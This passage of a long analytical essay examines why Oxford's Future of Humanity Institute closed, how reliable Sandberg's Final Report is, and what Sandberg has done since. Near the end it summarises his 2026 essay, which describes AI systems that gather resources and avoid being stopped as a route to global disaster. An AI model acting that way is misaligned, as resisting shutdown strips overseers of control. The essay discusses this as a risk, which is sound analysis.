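Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked at FHI for four years as an administrator and later ran a similar centre at Cambridge, disagrees with Flynn. In a comment that Ough quotes, he wrote that in his time FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". In the discussion of Sandberg's report he added that the breakdown was not one-sided, and that he had partly repaired relations with the Faculty and the Oxford Martin School, at least for a while. He expected Bostrom's poor handling of the Faculty to prove the largest single cause of the closure. He had left before the freeze, so he was judging from earlier years. But if one administrator could improve relations, the Faculty can't have been hostile to FHI from the start.

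The offences Ough lists are small. Staff used Gmail when the university wanted them to use Outlook, and travelled without risk assessments. Once FHI forgot to cancel a SIM card it had bought for a visitor, and the Faculty had to pay the monthly charges. Such offences wouldn't be reason enough to close an institute, but they tried the patience of the Faculty's office over matters unrelated to FHI's research. FHI depended on that office for its appointments and grants.

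The most serious criticism from inside came from Cotton-Barratt, the mathematician who led the Research Scholars Programme. His resignation letter of August 2021, which he showed to Ough, praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who put his own research ahead of FHI's relations with the university. Cotton-Barratt had shared the letter with staff and a few allies, and somebody else passed it to the Faculty. Bostrom thought the letter was well-meaning but said that it "set us back administratively by about a year". It is better evidence than most later recollections, because Cotton-Barratt wrote it while he still hoped FHI would improve. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar who became a critic of the institute, told Ough after the closure that Bostrom's stubbornness was good in a philosopher but bad in the head of an institute with political problems.

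FHI also tried to bypass the Faculty. It asked Open Philanthropy, its biggest donor, to suggest to the vice-chancellor, who runs the university, that FHI should have more autonomy. FHI staff told Ough that this was poorly received. That is understandable, since a donor was in effect asking the university to overrule one of its own faculties.

In the Final Report, Sandberg accepts part of the blame. He writes that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics and sociality" and that it made serious missteps with other parts of the university because it misjudged how they would take its messages.

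### The 1996 email and the collapse of FTX

In January 2023 Sandberg posted on Twitter Bostrom's apology for a 1996 email to the Extropians' mailing list. In the email, Bostrom had written that black people were less intelligent than white people and had used a racial slur. Bostrom published the email himself after learning that a critic was about to do so. The Oxford Blue, a student newspaper, reported that the university had opened an investigation, and Oxford suspended Bostrom until it ended. Bostrom (2023) later added the outcome, dated 10 August 2023, to his apology, reporting that the university did not consider him a racist and believed that the apology was sincere.

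Bostrom says that when he asked, the university told him the email had nothing to do with the closure. This too rests on his word. The dates only partly support him. The freeze began more than two years before the email became public, so the email can't have caused it, but the decision not to renew contracts came just months after the investigation.

FHI certainly lost time because of the affair. For about seven months Bostrom could not contact his colleagues or do any work for the institute. Ough heard that when Bostrom's colleagues asked the university about FHI's future, it refused to speak to them because this was a matter for the director, whom it had suspended.

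The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, two months before the apology. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been planning large donations to causes like FHI's, and his fraud hurt the reputations of people associated with him. But the collapse also came too late to explain the freeze.

### The plans to save it

Senior staff spent these years looking for a solution. They considered keeping Bostrom in charge of research while a chief executive managed the institute, which would have addressed Cotton-Barratt's main complaint. They also considered joining one of Oxford's colleges or leaving the university altogether, as the AI governance team had done, but they were reluctant to give up the connection with Oxford. They got as far as discussing a transfer with the Faculty of Physics. FHI staff suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of sabotaging that plan, but Ough reports no evidence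 for this.

Bostrom may have been preparing for the end before the Faculty made its decision. A commenter discussing Sandberg's report pointed out that the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, where Bostrom now listed himself as principal researcher, had existed as a company since August 2023. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" himself in 2019 or 2020, and that the closure was a relief. The AI researcher Lewis Hammond learned of it in March 2024, when a university IT worker told him at his desk that FHI was closing and that he would have to return his computer. At a farewell gathering in a pub, Ord called the closure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes.

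### The other institute in the same Faculty

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), founded in 2018, is a useful comparison because the same Faculty hosted both it and FHI. GPI studied how people can do the most good, and its subjects included existential risk and AI. Like FHI, it had close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out which uses of money and time help others most.

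GPI could raise money during FHI's freeze. Open Philanthropy recommended a £2,065,000 grant to GPI some time after August 2022, and two more, worth £2,395,000 together, after February 2023. Part of the money from the later grants went through Oxford University. The restrictions on FHI therefore don't seem to have applied to every institute of its kind, and dislike of FHI's research topics is unlikely to have been the main reason for them.

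Ough describes GPI as "less zany" and easier for other academics to understand. Its researchers published in leading philosophy journals such as *Noûs* and *Ethics*, and Bowerman said the Faculty valued this kind of work. GPI also received some of its operating money through a charity outside the university, the Effective Ventures Foundation, which may have spared the Faculty some administration.

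Ough's article and book both present the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) as having survived the Faculty's bureaucracy, but it closed at the end of July 2025, 15 months after FHI. Its closing notice gives no reason. The Faculty may have been a hard place for any institute of this kind, or GPI may have closed for reasons of its own. The comparison with FHI is weaker than it looked in 2024, but it still shows that one institute with similar interests could raise money at Oxford when FHI could not. This suggests that FHI's trouble came more from its size and its dealings with the Faculty than from its ideas.

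## What does Sandberg's Final Report say, and how far can it be relied on?

Much of what outsiders know about FHI comes from Sandberg's Final Report, so his reliability matters. In the preamble, Sandberg calls it an "epitaph" and an oral history from some of FHI's members, and warns that it will be neither unbiased nor complete. Former colleagues gave him comments, but the perspective is his own.

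### A history finished before the end

The longest part of the report, 33 of its 92 pages, covers FHI's research topic by topic. The history takes 12 pages and the lessons five. The rest includes a chapter on popular science, a collection of old mission statements and 25 pages of photographs. One photograph shows the "Duck of Existential Risk", a big black rubber duck that Sandberg gave the office because programmers sometimes find their mistakes by explaining a problem to a toy.

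Oxford's research archive dates the deposit of Sandberg's report to 12 April 2024, four days before FHI closed. The person who shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum the day after the closure wrote that it had come out with the announcement. Sandberg therefore wrote it while he still worked for Oxford, with FHI as the publisher, and without the benefit of hindsight about the closure. The archive lists the report's review status as "Reviewed (other)" and names no reviewer.

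The Final Report's plain facts are easy to check. It has 155 footnotes, many of which link to archived copies of FHI's website, where a reader can look up a grant or a conference. Sandberg also makes fun of the institute's self-promotion, calling its 2011 mission statement "boastful" and remarking that the boasting was back by 2020. Most of his errors are small. For example, he dates a conference in Puerto Rico to 2015 in the text and to January 2016 in a caption.

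His claims about influence need more caution. Sandberg writes, without giving a source, that a 2021 study of government measures against COVID-19, co-written by FHI researchers, is one of the ten most referred-to papers in the history of the journal *Science*. If he means citations, this can't be right, because a three-year-old paper would have had to overtake classics such as Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1974 article on biases in judgement, which has tens of thousands of citations. He may have meant a measure of media attention.

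The evidence on policy shows that officials listened to FHI, but not that any government made a different decision because of it. Eight FHI researchers were invited to speak to the British parliament. The prime minister quoted *The Precipice*, Ord's 2020 book on existential risk, at the United Nations, and another minister praised a report on national resilience that FHI had co-written.

### Advice for the next FHI

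Sandberg's main lesson from FHI's successes is to work on a subject before it becomes fashionable and then stay with it for years. That takes stability, so he thinks long-term funding with few restrictions on topic is worth more than a large amount of funding. FHI's finances support this only in part. Its 2018 grant was both large and unrestricted, but much of it went unspent because the Faculty had stopped FHI from hiring.

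He also recommends hiring people from many disciplines and backgrounds. FHI's members gave technical support to the pharmacology department and hosted delegations of civil servants, often with interesting results. But the Faculty made it nearly impossible to appoint senior people whose home discipline wasn't philosophy. Sandberg adds that the demand for a conventional academic career sometimes kept FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups. He says operations staff should be curious too, since the most successful ones at FHI joined the discussions and helped write papers.

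Sandberg lists the habits he thinks made FHI what it was, for anyone who wants to start a similar institute. FHI tolerated eccentrics and tried to shield them from the university's bureaucracy. It held very few planning meetings and cared little about credentials or mainstream acceptance. It also employed people on two- or three-year contracts. He says Oxford makes it almost impossible to fire anyone, so a short contract was the only way to take a chance on somebody who might not work out. He thought these contracts also attracted people who loved the work and put off "careerists".

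In *Thoughts at the End of an Era*, the farewell essay on his blog, Sandberg is less enthusiastic about short contracts, conceding that they were bad for people's careers and hurt the institute once it couldn't hire. In the online discussion of his report, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argued that short contracts also put off established academics who would have to give up a permanent post, especially those with families, and that not all of them are careerists. A commenter called ClimateDoc concluded that if a university's dismissal rules are the problem, a new institute could set up outside a university and offer reasonable job security. The success of the AI governance team after it left Oxford supports this. Sandberg's advice on contracts is best read as advice for working inside a place like Oxford.

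The contracts may also have reduced disagreement within FHI. Sandberg suspects in his essay that its members had come to share a model of the world and the future that needed "more constant challenge". He doesn't link this to the contracts, but by his own account they favoured the people who most loved FHI's existing work. FHI let about 70% of its recruits go without offering an extension, and it probably lost some who would have challenged the shared model.

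His advice on management has a similar tension. In the recipe, he writes that FHI gave "minimal weight" to structure, plans and hierarchy. Under failures, he writes that an organisation has to replace its informal ways with a proper internal structure as it grows, and that FHI "somewhat failed" to do this. Both can be true, because four people have only six working relationships among them, while 40 people have 780, too many for conversations at a whiteboard to keep everyone informed. Sandberg says that flexible structure is better than little structure, but not at what size FHI should have changed, or into what. He also lists office politics among the things FHI paid little attention to, but warns imitators in the same list not to ignore institutional politics, so anyone who copied FHI faithfully would repeat a mistake he admits to.

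Sandberg has doubts about copying FHI at all. He quotes an unnamed member who thought that FHI depended on rare people and a particular intellectual culture, and that an administrator who reproduced only its organisation would create a "cargo cult", copying the outward form without whatever made it work. Sandberg concludes that a new institute should first ask which topics are important and let them guide everything else. This is sensible, but it makes his account of FHI's organisation less useful as a recipe. If the people and topics mattered most, the short contracts and rare meetings may have contributed little, and nobody can separate these effects by looking at one institute.

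### Which ideas began at FHI

Sandberg is least reliable when he lists a dozen concepts as "originally invented at FHI". By his own footnotes, at least three of them are older than the institute, which opened in 2005. In 2002, Bostrom wrote about existential risk and introduced differential technological development, the idea of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. "Astronomical waste", the enormous loss of potential future lives for every year that humanity delays settling space, comes from a 2003 paper that Sandberg calls "pre-FHI" earlier in the report. He also credits FHI with exploratory engineering, but Drexler was known for his work on nanotechnology well before he joined in 2011.

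Other items are safer to rely on. One is the "unilateralist's curse", which comes from a 2016 paper by Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Sandberg about actions that any one member of a group can take on behalf of everyone. Suppose ten laboratories could each publish a dangerous discovery, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding that publication would do good. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, even though every laboratory means well and is usually right. Bostrom and his co-authors proposed that people in this position should defer to the group or, better, build institutions that coordinate their decisions.

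Sandberg similarly overstates FHI's role when he says it pioneered systematic surveys of experts about the future of AI. The 2009 conference survey came before his and Bostrom's. FHI may still have done more than anyone else to make such surveys common.

What counts as FHI's work is also often unclear. Sandberg includes books by outside associates, such as Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), about an economy of emulated brains, and a paper on economic growth and existential risk that an FHI intern, Leopold Aschenbrenner, published through GPI. He warns readers that his survey of the research may look like claiming credit, and says that associates did most of the work of building some of the fields. This makes the survey fairer than the list of inventions, which has no such warning.

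### What the history leaves out

The Final Report doesn't mention Bostrom's 1996 email, his suspension, FTX or Cotton-Barratt's resignation letter. Sandberg can't have forgotten the email, since he had posted Bostrom's apology for it himself. A reader with no other source would think FHI's last years were purely a struggle with slow administrators. Sandberg also gives no explanation from the Faculty for the freeze.

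The Final Report also never names Elon Musk. Sandberg records the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants, but not that the money came from Musk. Yet in July 2015 FHI announced on its website, under a headline that began with Musk's name, that he was funding research at Oxford and Cambridge. According to Ough, critics later used Musk's enthusiasm against FHI, which may be why Sandberg left him out.

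Sandberg does include some of the missing criticism. He admits to both problems that Cotton-Barratt's letter blamed on Bostrom, poor delegation and neglect of the university, but he always describes them as things that "we" got wrong. He is therefore less honest about who made FHI's mistakes than about the mistakes themselves.

Sandberg's report takes an admiring tone towards the operations staff and presents their overwork as devotion. It prints a tribute in which Bostrom praises their heroic efforts, including Singh's 22-hour days. In the discussion of the report, Flynn confirmed those hours but wrote that such sacrifices later had "terrible consequences" for people's health and family lives, and sometimes for their careers. Ó hÉigeartaigh recalled that FHI praised people for overworking when it should have fixed the causes, and said that this contributed to his leaving. Both men knew the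 work from the inside, so the overwork was probably also a failure of management.

### Was the research any good?

In *Thoughts at the End of an Era* Sandberg says that he stayed at FHI because it combined "substance and play". The substance was the attempt to make practical progress on the biggest questions about humanity's future. His examples of play are a theory of which equations on a pane of glass remain true when read from the other side, and his own paper on what would happen if blueberries replaced the Earth. He also writes that in their serious work FHI's researchers often only "marked a likely mining spot" after breaking their tools on the rock, and then moved on.

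Cremer is much harsher. She told Ough that a good part of FHI's research was poor and perhaps even harmful to people's understanding of global risk. She objects partly to FHI's method. FHI tended to study AI, engineered diseases and other threats one by one, whereas she thinks researchers should study the institutions and incentives that raise the overall level of risk. Ough illustrates this with factory farming, which makes diseases more likely to pass from animals to people. Better protective equipment limits the damage from an outbreak but doesn't remove this cause.

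FHI's usual reply was that this approach is valid but unlikely to produce quick results, especially for a small institute. That is a reasonable defence of its choice of topics, but it doesn't answer the charge of low quality. In her remarks to Ough, Cremer doesn't name any papers she thinks are bad, so her criticism is hard to test.

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute gave Ough a more specific criticism. Bostrom's best-known examples involve a single AI system that pursues one goal and takes over the world, but Baum thinks events are moving towards many systems. He was reluctant to call Bostrom's examples a mistake, because hardly any capable AI existed at the time, and he credited FHI with backing up its fame with serious research. Drexler, who was at FHI, also disagreed with the focus on a single system. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that a collection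 of specialised AI services could do most of what people want from superintelligence, with little need for a single agent that has goals of its own. So the shared model that worried Sandberg did face some disagreement within FHI, at least on AI.

The attacks in the press were less about the research. Ough reports that The Guardian ran the headline "Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher" and retold the scandals of effective altruism. Other critics, including the writer Émile Torres, took Bostrom's email as evidence that longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority, grew out of a hateful form of eugenics. Citing a donor or an old email doesn't show that a calculation is wrong. But Sandberg counts FHI's influence on effective altruism among the institute's achievements, so an account of FHI's legacy should include the movement's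 failures too.

The best defence of FHI came from Fin Moorhouse, who had worked there with Ord. In a comment on Sandberg's report, he listed more than a dozen ideas, from information hazards (true information that can do harm) to the work on the Fermi paradox. He also said that FHI had, as far as he knew, started the first serious research effort on AI governance, and that it had helped make engineered pandemics a priority. A commenter, Arepo, replied that an ordinary philosophy faculty would find this a short list of papers for nearly two decades.

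Moorhouse makes a strong case that FHI was influential, and Ough gives a fair estimate of how much. Ough thinks others would eventually have invented AI governance without FHI, but later and with fewer trained people. Influence does not establish quality, however, as one of Sandberg's own examples shows. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, working on a programme connected with FHI, estimated that automation could threaten 47% of jobs. Sandberg describes the estimate as widely cited "and misunderstood". Ough also suggests that Bostrom's vivid warnings may have made people like Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, more aware of how powerful AI could become. If so, FHI may have encouraged the race it warned about.

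Sandberg thinks it is too early to judge FHI's value, and Bostrom told Ough the same. That is true of its effect on the long-run future, but it is a convenient answer to critics of the research, since anyone can already check a paper's assumptions and arithmetic. Sandberg also suggests that people overlook how useful FHI was as a meeting place. This is more persuasive, because so many of its former members went on to work in the fields it had helped to start.

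### Sandberg since the closure

After FHI closed, Sandberg kept a base in Oxford but moved much of his work to the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, which isn't part of a university. He hoped its new Mimir Centre for Long Term Futures would become "something akin to FHI for all of northern Europe". The institute's page on him also lists ties to the Uehiro Centre, to a bioethics centre in Belgrade, to the AI Objectives Institute, which he helped to start, and to ALLFED, a non-profit that studies how to feed people after a global disaster.

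He remains a generalist. The unNatural Selection podcast episode *Intelligence Eats Reality* introduces him as a researcher on subjects from neurotechnology to extraterrestrial life. A newer line of work appears in *Law, Liberty and Leviathan*, a talk for the Foresight Institute, where he treats laws, markets and even queues as tools that help people coordinate despite their limited minds. He argues that if such tools already extend human thinking, AI software can extend it too, which would change how societies organise themselves.

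Sandberg also still wants more places like FHI. He told Ough that today's culture is too pessimistic and averse to risk, and that groups of creative people have often produced breakthroughs when they had the means to build things. His examples were the cafés of 1920s Vienna, the computer laboratory Xerox PARC, Los Alamos and ancient Athens, though he didn't claim that FHI was close to their level. These are all famous successes, and estimating how often such groups succeed would require counting the forgotten ones too.

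Sandberg's book *Grand Futures* has been slow to appear. The podcast Hear This Idea (2023) described it as "upcoming" in April 2023, and Ough wrote in 2025 that Sandberg was soon to publish it. Sandberg says in the Final Report that the book will contain most of the programme's results, so until it comes out, readers have to take much of that part of FHI's research on trust.

By autumn 2026 he was speaking mainly about AI. IT-säkerhetspodden's *Anders Sandberg om allt du behöver veta om AI 2026* (2026), a Swedish podcast interview recorded on 10 September, presents him as someone who isn't worried about AI and thinks its problems can be solved. He complained that people picture the future through stock images, and that the robot skeleton from the *Terminator* films is a poor guide to the risks of AI.

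Sandberg sounded more alarmed two months later in *AI-kapplöpningen definierar vår framtid* ("The AI race defines our future"), an essay that the Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences published on 16 November 2026. He urged Swedish decision-makers to plan for a radically different world. He wrote that politicians assume nobody means what they say, so they look for a hidden motive when the heads of AI companies warn about their own products. He thought Washington and Beijing were beginning to take the warnings literally, but Brussels had not yet begun to.

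The essay is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Sandberg cited figures from Anthropic, which said that AI led 1% of its research projects in January 2026 and 26% in August. He cautioned that more code doesn't always mean more progress, but pointed out that a company can start extra AI researchers in the cloud quickly and cheaply.

He then recalled the view, developed at FHI in the 2000s and among futurists before that, that such a process would be extremely dangerous. On this view, an AI could have almost any goal, most goals would lead it to gather resources and avoid being stopped, and most goals pursued far enough would do humanity great harm. He still considers rapid self-improvement one of the likelier routes to a global disaster, partly because companies and countries that feel they must win the race have a reason to cut corners on safety.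 This is compatible with the optimism of the podcast, since a problem can be both very dangerous and solvable. His concern also does not depend on superintelligence being close. He wrote that terrorists, hackers and authoritarian states are already using existing AI.
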